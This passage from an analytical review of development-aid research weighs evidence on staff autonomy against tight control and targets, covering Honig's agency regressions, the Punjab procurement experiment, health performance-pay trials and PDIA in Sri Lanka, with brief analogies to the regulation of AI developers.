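Y is the mark for agency k's project i in country j. U is the country's fragility score, A is the agency's autonomy score, X is any other project features, such as size, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. αₖ is a fixed effect, a constant specific to each agency. The theory predicts that β₂ is positive, meaning that fragility lowers marks less for more autonomous agencies.

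The regression includes a constant for each agency because agencies rate projects differently. A project that KfW rates 4 may be worse than one that IFAD rates 3, and an agency that rates generously would look successful if Honig simply compared averages. With the constants, the regression compares each project only with others from the same agency.

This protection also hides any direct effect of autonomy. Honig's autonomy score never changes for a given agency, so αₖ absorbs that effect along with the agency's marking habits. Suppose one agency averages 4.5 in stable countries and 4.0 in fragile ones, while another averages 5.0 and 4.9. The regression measures a fall of 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The result would be the same if the first agency had averaged 6.0 and 5.5, putting it ahead in both groups of countries. The regression can therefore be used to compare the agencies'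 slopes, but not to determine which agency did better in any country.

In the simplest version, Honig estimated β₁ at −0.170 and β₂ at 0.205, so one extra point of fragility changes an agency's marks by −0.170 + 0.205A. Marks fall by about 0.055 per point for the European Commission, the least autonomous agency in the sample (A = 0.56), and by about 0.006 for DFID, the most autonomous (A = 0.80).

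Honig compares Armenia and Nigeria, which scored 7 and 17 for fragility in 2014. Armenia was roughly one standard deviation more stable than average, and Nigeria was about one standard deviation less stable. As fragility rises from 7 to 17, the least autonomous agency's predicted marks fall by a little over 0.5, and the most autonomous agency's by about 0.06. Half a point is noticeable when most marks lie between 3 and 5.5, though fragility, autonomy and the agency constants together explain only a tenth of the variation in marks.

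All nine agencies had lower marks in more fragile countries, and autonomy limited the decline but did not reverse it. Honig allows that tight control may be the better strategy in predictable places, where headquarters can work out in advance what staff should do and discretion mainly gives them room for mistakes or self-dealing. The regression cannot show where that advantage ends, because the answer depends on the heights of the two lines as well as their slopes. Evidence that tight control sometimes works better has to come from other sources.

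The result is also smaller under stricter comparisons. When Honig added a constant for each country, so that the regression compared Nigeria in one year with Nigeria in another, β₂ barely changed. When he also compared projects only within the same one of 222 narrow sectors, β₂ fell to 0.107 and was significant only at the 10 percent level. That reduces the difference between the two extreme agencies over ten points of fragility from about 0.49 to 0.26. The smaller sample may explain some of the drop, since Honig had sector codes for only 7,370 projects, but some of the original pattern probably reflects the kind of work the agencies did.

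### Work that is hard to count

*Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2018) examines the kind of work more closely, using a larger set of over 14,000 projects. *Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig, 2020) summarises the finding that autonomous agencies' advantage in fragile places comes from sectors where outsiders cannot easily verify what a project achieved. The advantage appears in managing a district's water for agriculture but not in installing drip irrigation, and in running a transport system but not in building a road.

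This fits the theory well. An inspector can drive along a finished road, so staff cannot easily fake meeting a target of 40 kilometres, and headquarters loses little by insisting on it. Nobody can inspect a better-run ministry in the same way, so the agency counts related outputs, such as workshops or manuals, and staff can deliver all of them without improving the ministry.

The book also compares four pairs of projects in Liberia and South Africa, each with one project from DFID and one from the US agency USAID. DFID's looser management did better in three pairs. The exception was an HIV programme in South Africa, the most measurable of the tasks, in the more stable country. According to Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of the book, USAID's focus on counting outputs worked very well for using antiretroviral drugs to reduce transmission from mothers to children.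 DFID's open-ended approach failed because nobody concentrated on delivering a simple treatment. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is the only direct comparison in Honig's work in which tight control did better.

### Counting people at training sessions

Honig describes one of the other pairs, from South Africa, in most detail. In the mid-2000s both agencies were trying to help municipalities there manage their money and deliver services. Their projects had nearly the same size, timing and goals, and both agencies hired contractors. South Africa was fairly predictable by the standards of aid work, so under the theory, discretion should bring less of an advantage there than in Liberia.

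USAID sent trainers to hold sessions of a day or two on subjects such as credit control. Its official indicator of success was that all staff in the finance department and the municipal secretariat had received training. In practice, the contractors counted the people in the room, or "bums on seats", as one participant put it. People did attend, but a trainer told Honig that the sessions contributed little because visitors had no authority over municipal staff, who sometimes said they were too busy.

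DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for two or three years. Each adviser assessed the local situation, wrote a work plan and reported progress against it. Honig compares this to letting students write their own exam questions, answer them and mark the answers. The arrangement gave London little control over its contractors, but it let advisers drop something that wasn't working and try something else.

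Honig interviewed 35 people about the two projects and concluded that DFID's had done clearly better, although only some municipalities changed their practices and others benefited little. People in the municipalities remembered their adviser, but Honig had to keep reminding them that the USAID project had existed. The USAID project's implementers told him they had known the training wasn't working but couldn't redesign it because of the targets. This was the project's second phase, and the first had used much the same model. USAID later placed some advisers in municipalities, but they had to report countable things such as meetings held and guidelines drafted.

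DFID ran the better project, but the official records give almost the opposite impression. USAID delivered its training and could report success, while DFID's evaluation showed mixed results. A legislator comparing the two records would probably have cut DFID's project.

Honig attributes the difference to domestic politics. DFID had its own cabinet minister and a stable budget. USAID answered to the State Department, and Congress earmarked almost three quarters of USAID's money. In the South African interviews, people mentioned Congress 13 times and Parliament once, when someone said that DFID staff didn't talk about it.

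A town with a full-time adviser for two years might improve more than a town given a day's training, however either agency manages its staff. Honig would reply that management explains this difference in help, because USAID chose a form that generated numbers. That seems right for this project, but the comparison still cannot separate the value of discretion from the value of having an adviser there every day. Honig also knew his own hypothesis when he judged the results.

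### Can agencies mark their own work?

The South African files raise a problem for the statistics, which rely on the same kind of marks. If meeting irrelevant targets can make a project look successful, the marks in a database may not show whether projects actually succeeded.

The agency constants remove any generosity that an agency applies equally to all its projects. Generosity biases Honig's estimate only if it changes with fragility, and changes more at some agencies than at others. If the staff of autonomous agencies have more say in their own evaluations and use it to excuse poor results in difficult countries, their leniency would look like good performance in the regression. The South African case suggests the opposite bias, because there the constrained agency overstated its success. If such agencies overstate most where nobody can check, their ratings would fall too little in fragile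 countries, and Honig's estimate would be too low.

Honig tried to resolve this in two ways. He controlled for who gave the marks (project staff, the agency's own independent evaluation office or an outside contractor), and β₂ hardly changed. He also read the archived files of about a dozen World Bank projects and graded them himself without knowing their official marks. His grades were all within one point of the Bank's, which is some evidence that the marks distinguish good projects from bad ones. But the effect in question is about half a point, and the archive check covered none of the other eight agencies.

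### Nine agencies, and one that stands apart

A more serious weakness is the small number of agencies. Autonomy varies only between agencies, and Germany's two agencies share a score, so the effective sample for estimating the effect of autonomy is closer to nine than to the nine thousand projects in the data.

Honig recognised this and reduced the data to nine observations, one for each agency, recording how much lower its average mark was in more fragile countries than in less fragile ones. Autonomy explained 43 percent of the variation in that drop, but with so few observations the relationship was significant only at the 10 percent level. He also estimated a separate slope for each agency. The table below gives the fall in marks in standard deviations of each agency's own marks, so that strict and lenient markers can be compared.

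| Agency | Projects | Autonomy score | Fall in marks over ten points of fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 586 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund | 538 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| World Bank | 3,531 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| GiZ | 108 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| KfW | 1,052 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| JICA | 672 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 999 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IFAD | 31 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| DFID | 1,795 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

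Honig thinks these slopes support the main result. The support comes mostly from DFID, which has by far the highest autonomy score and almost no decline. The European Commission has the lowest score but a gentler decline than five more autonomous agencies, and the declines of the four agencies with scores of about 0.67 range from 0.22 to 0.67. If each agency counts equally, the correlation between autonomy and a gentler slope is about 0.4 with DFID and slightly below zero without it.

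The calculation is rough, and the other eight agencies' scores are so close together that a real effect among them would be hard to detect. Still, it means that the statistical finding is largely about DFID. DFID may have coped well with fragile states because its staff had discretion, but it may also have had better staff, more money for difficult places or closer ties to governments in former colonies. Nine agencies are too few to tell these explanations apart. Honig's slides report tests with other measures of good donor practice, meant to show that autonomy is more than a label for general competence. These tests help, but they use the same nine agencies.

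The regression includes no agencies from the bottom of the autonomy scale. Honig calculated autonomy scores for 33 donors, and the lowest-scoring donor in the regression, the European Commission, ranks 19th. USAID, the main example of excessive control in the case studies, ranks 30th and is not included. Honig suspects that insecure agencies are less willing to collect or release embarrassing ratings. He expects their absence mainly to make the effect harder to detect, but concedes that he would miss a curved relationship in which the most tightly controlled agencies do better than those in the middle.

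### Fragility, selection and staff

Another doubt is that the fragility index may not measure unpredictability. A country can be poor, violent and badly governed in much the same way for twenty years, which makes it a hard place to work but not an unpredictable one. Honig replies that aid workers and the World Bank describe fragile states as unpredictable, and that the result holds when he uses only the security, political, economic or social part of the index. These separate tests show that no single part of the index produces the result, but they leave open whether discretion helps staff deal with surprises or just with weak governments. The difference matters for deciding when a plan should be easy to change.

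Agencies also choose where to work, so autonomous agencies could keep their scores from falling in fragile states by avoiding the worst assignments there, even without good judgment. To test this, Honig counted each agency's projects in every country, sector and year, which gave over 900,000 combinations, most with no projects. Autonomous agencies were no more or less likely than others to work in fragile places. The test is convincing about countries and sectors, but it can't show whether an agency picked an easier town or a more cooperative ministry within the same sector.

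Finally, nobody assigned autonomy to agencies at random. *Choices, choices*, an International Growth Centre commentary on the book, objects that giving staff discretion presumes they are motivated to do the right thing, and that better hiring may matter more. It also questions Honig's suggestion that agencies keep measuring results but stop managing by them, because staff who know that an evaluator will eventually look at an indicator are likely to work towards it anyway. Where a final outcome can be measured, the commentary prefers contracts that pay for that outcome and leave the method open, much as Barder and Ramalingam proposed.

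Honig accepts part of this. He would use payment for results where the outcome is measurable and hard to manipulate, and discretion where it isn't. For support outside aid, he cites research by Aghion and co-authors on private firms in 11 rich countries during the recession that began in 2008. In the industries the recession hit hardest, firms that left more decisions to local plant managers did better than centralised ones. Firms report profits and sales, so that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a project.

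### What engineers found in Nigeria

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018), a study of Nigeria's civil service, also avoids self-marking, in this case by using independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 public projects had been completed. It combines these with a survey of management practices in the organisations responsible. Because all the organisations belonged to one civil service, they shared a government and a national political climate, which Honig's nine agencies did not.

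Rasul and Rogger found that projects were more complete where bureaucrats had more autonomy, and less complete where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated that projects were 18 percent more complete with each standard deviation of additional autonomy, and 14 percent less complete with each standard deviation of additional incentives and monitoring.

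The second result is more surprising, given Honig's claim about where control is useful. An engineer can usually see whether a building is finished, so by Honig's reasoning monitoring should work fairly well here. Perhaps the monitoring in Nigeria was poor, or bureaucrats spent their time satisfying it. Managers may also have tightened supervision in offices that were already failing, in which case the failures caused the monitoring. Rasul and Rogger describe their results as associations, because a survey taken at one time can't support more than that. Completion is also a measure of output, so a finished clinic counts in full even if no nurse ever works there.

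### When outside scrutiny helps

A later study with a larger database complicates the conclusion that outsiders should leave agencies alone. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, by Honig, Lall and Parks, examined 20,686 projects by 12 donors in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. It tested whether projects improve when a donor adopts an access-to-information policy, which entitles anybody to request its documents.

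Donors adopted these policies at different times, so the researchers could compare how a donor's marks changed after adoption with how marks changed over the same period at donors whose rules stayed the same. This design, called difference-in-differences, is stronger than the one in Honig's earlier article, which had only a single autonomy score for each agency and so could not track changes in an agency's autonomy.

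A policy on its own raised marks by an average of only 0.02 on the six-point scale, well within the margin of error. When the policy let people appeal refusals to an independent body, marks rose by 0.29, enough to move a typical project from the middle of the ranking to nearly the 60th percentile. This is probably because, without appeals, officials with something to hide can reject an awkward request on a technicality, and nobody inside the agency has much reason to stop them. The Asian Development Bank reported that after it introduced appeals, requests increased almost fortyfold and the share it refused fell by more than 90 percentage points.

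Few of these improvements can have come from correcting individual projects. The World Bank decided only 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, and only 10 of the final decisions came before the project had ended. Honig and colleagues think officials take more care because somebody might ask questions later. In World Bank data, they found that appeals in a country were followed by better project ratings and more spending on preparing and supervising projects, especially if the appeals had succeeded.

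The benefit also varied by country. It was about 0.39 where civic groups and the press were strongest and 0.18 where they were weakest, presumably because a right to documents does little good if nobody can use them. It was close to zero in countries with strong courts and little corruption, which had other ways to catch bad projects.

The number of donors is again small. Nine of the 12 had an appeals process by 2016, and four of those, all development banks, introduced it between 2010 and 2012. If something else improved the development banks in those years, its effect could be mistaken for that of the appeals process. Honig and colleagues got similar results when they left out the World Bank, and when they included only projects that started within about two years of the change. They found no effect for a different sign of a strict policy, a rule that documents are public by default, which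 makes it less likely that the appeals process merely identifies well-run donors.

The two studies differ on caution. In the earlier one, a USAID official complains that constraints from above "make you cautious", which Honig counts as a drawback. In the later one, a World Bank employee in Ankara recalls that a Turkish activist's appeals over an emergency recovery project created "a culture of caution and carefulness". The activist lost because the document she wanted did not exist, but staff began paying closer attention to internal rules, which the authors count as a benefit.

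Both can be right, because the two kinds of pressure affect staff differently. With a target, staff have to keep producing what was set beforehand, even after they learn that it is useless. A right to documents leaves the decision with them, but they may have to show somebody how they made it. This can still make people timid, and the average improvement of 0.29 may include some projects where it did.

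An agency can also have wide discretion and still face enforceable scrutiny. DFID, the most autonomous agency in Honig's first sample, was subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which lets people appeal to an independent commissioner. In 2008 the commissioner ordered DFID to release the winning bid for a consultancy contract and all the bidders' scores. DFID then began to release such documents automatically, and in 2015 a radio journalist in Anguilla used the precedent to obtain the tender papers for an audit of two local banks.

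## Field experiments: freedom to decide, monitoring and payment for targets

Honig could not tell whether freedom had made DFID effective or whether DFID had been given more freedom because it was effective. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning freedom by lottery. If the groups are large enough, they will be much alike at the start, so the treatment is the most likely explanation for any large difference that appears later. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran such a lottery in the Pakistani province of Punjab among about 600 procurement officers, the civil servants who buy supplies for government offices.

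### Buying paper in Punjab

When a teacher asks for pens, the procurement officer usually collects three quotes, picks the cheapest and checks the delivery. The officer then takes the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, a separate agency that must approve the payment before the supplier receives it. Staff there can always delay approval by asking for another document, and this is their main source of power over the officers. When the researchers asked officers what would damage their careers, many more rated incomplete paperwork a severe problem than rated overpaying one, although the government's stated aim is value for money.

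The researchers randomly divided the offices into four groups, one of which carried on as before. Officers in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash that they could spend without prior approval. For their other purchases, the finance department issued a fixed list of the documents the Accountant General could demand. In the performance-pay group, a committee ranked officers on value for money and paid bonuses of two months' salary to the top 7.5 percent, one month's to the next 22.5 percent and half a month's to the next 45 percent. The fourth group had both autonomy and performance pay.

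The outcome was the price paid for 25 ordinary goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, across some 21,000 purchases. Because a lower price may just reflect lower quality, officers entered each item's features in an online system so that the researchers could compare prices for similar items. The researchers also visited random offices to check the entries and found no false ones.

Autonomy lowered prices by 8 to 9 percent. Performance pay lowered them by about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, and adding it to autonomy brought no further saving. Officers in every group kept buying the same kinds and amounts of goods, so the savings did not come from worse supplies. The Punjab experiment shows that autonomy helped on average there, a question Honig's statistics could not settle.

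### Why the supervisor mattered

To work out when prior approval is worth having, Bandiera and colleagues built a model in which both the officer and the monitor can be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or merely slow. They illustrated it with these prices, where 100 is the least a supplier would accept:

| | Good monitor | Bad monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good officer** | 100 | 135 | 100 |
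| **Bad officer** | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A good monitor lowers the price a bad officer pays from 123 to 113. A bad monitor makes all officers pay more, either by demanding bribes or because suppliers charge extra when they expect late payment. Suppose half the officers are bad. Without monitors, the average price is 111.5. With monitors, it is 106.5 if all the monitors are good and 136.5 if they are all bad, so prior approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad.

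The table also suggests why bonuses may achieve little. A bonus that turns a bad officer into a good one saves 13 under a good monitor but only 3 under a bad one, because the bad monitor then causes most of the excess. Rewarding an AI company's safety team for meeting a security standard could likewise achieve little if another department controls the budget.

To test the model, the researchers used the share of payments a branch approved in June as a sign of how bad a monitor it was. Unspent budgets in Punjab lapse at the end of that month, so a branch that holds up payments all year will approve a large share of them then. Where the June share was below 22 percent, autonomy made no difference to prices. Where it was higher, autonomy lowered prices by about 13 percent on average. Performance pay showed the opposite pattern, lowering prices by about 6 percent under prompt monitors but not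 at all once the June share reached 48 percent.

This part of the study is weaker than the main result. The lottery assigned treatments to officers, but monitors weren't assigned to districts at random, so districts with slow monitors may be unusual in other ways. There were also only 26 districts. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance but thought of it while discussing the experiment with participants, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance.

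Other evidence from the same experiment makes chance a less plausible explanation. Autonomy shortened the longest delays only where the monitor was slow. Splitting the districts by officers' complaints about the Accountant General, instead of by the June share, gave similar results, particularly for autonomy. Officers with autonomy also spent 16 percent more time on procurement, and less of it negotiating approvals. This extra effort probably explains more of the savings than faster payment does, since faster payment alone could explain them only if suppliers charged about 242 percent interest a year.

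Applied to AI, the model implies that a legislature shouldn't assume a reviewer with a veto over new AI systems will improve decisions. The reviewer has to be clearly better motivated than the developer, and reasonably quick. In Punjab, the officers and their monitors came from the same culture and faced similar temptations. A government institute that earns nothing from an AI system's release has incentives that differ more from the developer's, so the case for requiring its prior approval is stronger than the case for requiring a monitor's approval of stationery purchases.

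### Checking before or afterwards

The officers' cash purchases still faced the usual audit after the end of the financial year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, suggests pairing greater freedom with rigorous audits like these. Later audits work for purchases such as pens because an overpriced box costs little and an auditor can discipline the buyer afterwards. But if a developer has already published a dangerous model's weights, an audit comes too late to prevent the harm.

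Governments may keep costly rules because they fear a rare scandal more than a steady small loss. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees to justify the strict rules in their sample. They also checked whether autonomy had led to a few grossly overpriced purchases even as the average price fell, and found that the highest prices had, if anything, fallen too.

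This result is reassuring about overpriced paper, but it is weak evidence about disasters. The analysis leaves out the top and bottom 1 percent of prices, most of which were typing errors. A bigger problem is that the sample is too small to rule out rare events. If something never happens in 21,000 independent purchases, its true frequency could still be as high as one in 7,000 (the usual 95 percent limit is three divided by the number of trials). Only some of these purchases were made under autonomy, so the limit for that group is higher. A risk of that size is acceptable when buying office supplies, but not for a developer whose worst case is a mass-casualty weapon.

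The experiment was also too short to change who applies for the job. More autonomy might attract officers who mean to abuse it, although giving monitors less power to extract bribes might attract more honest people to that role.

### Paying clinics by results

The Punjab bonuses rewarded a general ranking. Health ministries and donors have tried performance-based financing, which is closer to a logframe with payments attached. A clinic receives a set fee for each service on a list, usually adjusted for quality. In one Nigerian scheme, it might earn $12 for a birth at the clinic, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child. By June 2017, 32 of the 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had piloted or expanded such schemes.

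Early results looked good, but the schemes changed several things at once. Clinics in many poor countries have no budget of their own and wait for the ministry to send drugs and equipment. Besides the fees, performance-based financing gave them a bank account, freedom to spend the money and more frequent supervision. A clinic might have improved because it could now buy a blood pressure cuff. To isolate the effect of the fees, researchers had to give other clinics the money and the freedom without the conditions.

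Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues (2021) report a large trial of this kind in *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care*. It covered 52 districts in three Nigerian states, home to over nine million people. A computer randomly assigned each district to payments based on performance indicators or to unconditional grants. Clinics in both groups had similar supervision and the same freedom to spend. Those paid for performance received twice as much money as those given grants, and could use up to half of it for staff bonuses. The table gives the change in coverage over three years, in percentage points.

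| Service | Payment for indicators | Unconditional grants | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births in a health facility | +17.9 | +7.7 | +10.1 |
| Use of modern contraception | +9.8 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Four or more antenatal visits | +2.8 | +5.1 | −2.5 |
| Third dose of the five-in-one childhood vaccine | +11.9 | +19.3 | −6.0 |
| Young children using treated bednets | +15.7 | +19.7 | −5.6 |

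Only the result for births is statistically strong. The figures for contraception and antenatal visits could easily be due to chance, and those for vaccines and nets are significant only at the 10 percent level. The vaccine figure also makes the unconditional grants look better than they should. Coverage in those districts started at 33 percent, against 48 percent in the others, so it had more room to grow, and it was still lower at the end. The clinics paid for targets were better stocked with delivery equipment, but their staff did no better on tests of clinical knowledge or in examining patients.

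The paid clinics had twice the money, so one would expect them to do better even if the conditions were useless. They mostly didn't, which is fairly strong evidence against paying for these indicators, at least in Nigeria. However, clinics with unconditional grants may have worked harder in the hope of earning bonuses later.

*Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the Nigerian data with those from Cameroon, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe and found much the same result. Payment for indicators did better than unconditional money on births in health facilities, but it brought no extra gain in antenatal visits, postnatal care, measles vaccination or contraception. The World Bank had funded many of these schemes, so its researchers had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. They also note that independent checks on clinics' claims can take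 up a fifth to a third of administrative costs, an expense that unconditional grants avoid.

They offer a plausible reason for the small effect. In five African countries, health workers carried out only about 50 to 60 percent of the steps that the World Health Organization recommends for antenatal care. At most a third of the shortfall consisted of steps that a worker had the knowledge and equipment to carry out but skipped. A bonus might lead workers to carry out those steps, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Bonuses may do more to increase births in health facilities, because staff can persuade a woman who comes for a check-up to return for the delivery.

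### Money, incentives and a result from Tanzania

Loha, Somville and colleagues (2026), in *Does dosage matter?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared eight Tanzanian districts that had a full performance scheme on top of simpler direct funding with six that had only the direct funding. Over four years, the fuller scheme improved 36 of 71 outcomes. For example, more women had four antenatal visits and more clinics had drugs in stock. In a reversal of the Nigerian pattern, the scheme had no effect on births in health facilities, even though each birth earned the clinic $12.50 and the scheme also paid community workers to escort women there.

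The Tanzanian study was not randomised, and its comparison doesn't separate the effect of incentives from that of extra money. The direct funding was about half as generous as the fuller scheme, and half of it already depended on a few indicators. Loha and colleagues suspect that the extra resources mattered most. They also point out that randomised studies with equal funding reached conflicting results. Incentives improved services in Rwanda but not in Cameroon. Neither payment for indicators nor unconditional money is therefore clearly better everywhere.

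The kind of financial incentive a government chooses may also matter little. *Financial Incentives to Increase Utilization of Reproductive, Maternal, and Child Health Services* (Neelsen, de Walque and colleagues, 2021) compares payments to clinics with vouchers and cash for patients, using studies of 52 programmes in 30 countries. All three produced modest average gains of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points on the services where they had a clear effect. Cash did better on antenatal visits, which depend heavily on whether a woman can afford the journey.

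### Did the targets distort the work?

The ordinary rules in Punjab provide the clearest support for the claim that targets distort effort. Officers had learned to worry more about complete files than fair prices, and prices fell when they needed fewer documents. Honig heard something similar in South Africa, where contractors kept filling training sessions they knew were useless.

The health schemes provide much less support for the idea that payment for targets pulls effort away from everything else. In Tanzania, no unpaid service got worse, and coverage with the tuberculosis vaccine, which earned the clinics nothing, rose by 12 percentage points more where the fuller scheme operated. Mothers there also reported that midwives became kinder. *Reviewing the evidence on health financing for effective coverage* (de Walque and Kandpal, 2022) reports data from six countries in which performance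 pay neither significantly raised nor lowered motivation or satisfaction, which does not support the common fear that bonuses destroy people's own wish to do good work.

Some evidence points the other way. In Cameroon and Nigeria, health workers in clinics paid for performance more often skipped certain steps that they had the skills and equipment to carry out. This may be partly because a clinic that has just received test kits can now be counted as skipping tests it previously couldn't do. Paying a fee for each service also gives staff a reason to provide unnecessary services, but data on this from poor countries are limited.

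These schemes were also a fairly gentle test of paying for targets. The Nigerian designers foresaw that clinics might neglect unpaid work, so they paid for the 20 services that clinics most often provide, which left little to neglect. In Tanzania, many of the unpaid items were parts of a visit that the clinic was paid for, so a midwife who wanted more patients had a reason to treat them well. The indicators were also close to the real goal, because the ministry wants children to be vaccinated, whereas a full training session is only a means to an end.

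The goals also stayed the same throughout. Printing paper was as easy to define in 2016 as in 2014, and vaccination still mattered at the end of the Nigerian trial. Unlike AI developers, no group in these trials had to cope with goals or tests going out of date. The 9 percent saving in Punjab therefore measures how well officers pursued a fixed goal when they had more freedom, but not how well they would have recognised that the goal needed to change.

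## Case studies of aid programmes designed to adapt

Some aid programmes are designed to change their methods, and occasionally their goals, as they go. These programmes are hard to test with randomised trials, because the treatment may end up looking nothing like the one researchers assigned, so most of the evidence comes from case studies. One much-discussed method, problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), was first proposed as a remedy for reforms that exist mainly on paper.

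### Reforms that look right

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012) observe in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* that aid has been good at building schools and roads but much worse at building organisations that can run them. One of the three reviewed the design of an African country's sixth large education project, which would pay for more schools and a more competent education ministry. The previous five projects, over twenty years, had attempted both but succeeded only in building schools.

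Their explanation is isomorphic mimicry, an idea they adapted from sociology, which means copying the outward form of a successful organisation or policy without its function. Their main example is public procurement. Funders want governments to buy supplies honestly and cheaply, but cannot easily observe whether they do. Funders can observe whether a country has a competitive bidding law, an independent procurement agency and published procedures, all of which count towards its score on international scorecards. A government passes the law, its score improves and the aid continues, while officials may go on buying from the same suppliers at the same prices.

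This doesn't require much dishonesty. A minister knows that the law will bring money and approval this year, whereas getting better value from suppliers is slow, uncertain and likely to anger somebody powerful. Because the money arrives either way, the minister has little reason to attempt the harder task. Andrews and colleagues call the result a capability trap, in which the government keeps reforming and funders keep paying, but performance stagnates or declines. An official who wanted to escape the trap would have to defend an unorthodox arrangement that scores badly.

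The paper cites earlier work by Andrews on public finance in Africa, where governments changed how they wrote budgets and kept accounts but not how they spent money. That fits the diagnosis of mimicry, but much of the paper's argument rests on illustrations, and mimicry is an easy explanation once a reform has failed. A bidding law that nobody follows in its second year could be mimicry or a sincere reform that needs ten years. To find out which, someone would have to check what the government pays for things.

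AI safety frameworks can have the same problem. A government can check whether a developer has published a framework far more easily than whether the framework's tests would catch a dangerous model. If publication alone satisfies regulators and customers, the developer has less reason to make the tests good.

### How problem-driven iterative adaptation works

A PDIA team begins by choosing a problem, which must be a failure of performance and not just the absence of somebody's preferred solution. An official who complains that the country has no bidding law must explain why that matters, then why that reason matters, and so on. In an example Andrews and colleagues use throughout, the underlying problem is that school textbooks cost 30 percent more than in neighbouring countries and have arrived a month late two years running.

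The team then breaks the problem into causes. In this case, the education ministry takes too long to specify the books, the finance ministry takes too long to authorise bidding, and nobody has formal evidence of the supplier's failures. The country also has only one supplier and its laws exclude foreign ones, so a competitive-bidding law alone would produce only one bidder.

Next, the team looks for a cause it has room to act on. It may be unable to change the law on foreign suppliers, but it can record when books arrive. Monitors might do this in a few districts for a month, reporting daily on which sources were reliable and adjusting their methods as they learned. The records would help the government hold the supplier to its contract. A cheap early success also helps the team keep its authority to continue if experiments fail or powerful people prefer the existing arrangement.

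The government might end up keeping its single supplier but signing contracts earlier and having local people inspect the deliveries. The books would arrive on time, even though the government would still score poorly on competitive bidding.

The method has four principles, each opposed to a common practice in aid:

| Principle | Practice it opposes |
|---|---|
| Solve a problem that local people have chosen | Import a "best practice" and treat its absence as the problem |
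| Give staff permission to experiment and depart from the norm | Design the whole project first, then require staff to carry it out as designed |
| Use each lesson immediately in the next step | Monitor spending and compliance, and evaluate results at the end |
| Involve many people, including those who will carry out the change | Let a few outside experts and senior officials hand the reform down |

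Andrews and colleagues propose PDIA for work in which staff must make many judgments, deal with people face to face and resist temptation, and in which nobody knows the right method in advance. They don't recommend it for everything, because conventional projects have done well at vaccinating children and building roads, where planners know what to do.

### Choosing industries in Sri Lanka

In August 2016, Sri Lankan officials asked Harvard's Center for International Development for the best method of choosing new industries to promote. The country had exported much the same goods for over two decades. Its Board of Investment and Export Development Board each had a list of industries from a different donor, but the officials did not know how the donors had chosen them. Harvard's staff replied that no single best method existed, and the government appointed a team to develop its own using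 problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA).

*Learning to Target for Economic Diversification* (Andrews, Ariyasinghe and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's work from September to December. At the first workshop, members diagrammed the reasons the country failed to attract investors. They scored each reason from 1 to 10 for its importance and for how much they could do about it soon. Inconsistent policies and obsolete laws were important, but the team could do little about them soon, so it picked three problems it could work on instead. The first was that the government had no method for choosing sectors. For each problem, the team set goals for two months, one month and two weeks ahead.

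Every two weeks or so, members met Harvard's facilitators to discuss what they had done, what they had learned and what to do next. The work on choosing sectors went roughly like this:

| Review | What the team had done | What it changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| After two weeks | Asked the World Bank and Harvard how they choose sectors | Replaced staff training with coordination between agencies as its third problem |
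| After about a month | Obtained the World Bank's checklist and tried it on nine sectors | Began replacing general questions with ones specific to Sri Lanka |
| 9 November | Expanded the trial to 17 sectors and 28 variables | Dropped the checklist's section on barriers to growth, which other sections largely covered |
| 7 December | Completed a template with 25 variables | Began working out how much weight each variable should have |
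| 22 December | Combined the data into scores and showed them to the trade minister | Left the country's existing assets out of the scores, because they were hard to reduce to one number |

The meeting with the minister was partly luck. In early December a donor had presented its own list of sectors to senior ministers, and the team feared nobody would look at its work. Then the minister asked for an update within days. The team had collected most of the data, but Harvard researchers had to merge it.

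When the team gave a quarter of the weight to Sri Lanka's current strength in a sector, clothing came first, although the country already sold plenty of it. Members therefore argued for giving more weight to future benefits and demand. Changing weights after seeing a ranking can be a way to make a favourite win, but the team could justify the change because the government had decided, before anyone calculated a score, that it wanted new industries.

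The other two problems were harder, and by December the team understood them better but had not solved them. It had found that the government had no central record of available land, and had identified 77 organisations with a stake in economic policy.

The team produced a working method and database in three months, which is a real achievement, even if the template came about a month later than they had planned in September. It is harder to say whether the government gained a lasting ability. The paper's 23 authors include everyone who took part, from the officials and their superiors to the Harvard facilitators, and the Open Society Foundations paid for the research. They wrote from documents produced every two weeks, which protects against faulty memory but not against a shared interest in success. In remarks printed with the team's finished work, *Sri Lanka report on sector targeting exercise*,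 Andrews, who helped invent the method, rated the members' local knowledge above that of any outside consultant he had seen.

The facilitators judged progress by how much the team learned and how many new people it engaged. A team could do well on both measures for months without solving its problem. *Learning to Engage New Investors for Economic Diversification* (Harrington, Andrews and McNaught, 2017) describes another of the five Sri Lankan teams and reaches almost the same conclusion, that an approach can emerge fairly quickly if a committed team has effective authority. That claim is hard to refute, because anyone can explain a team's failure by saying it lacked commitment or authority.

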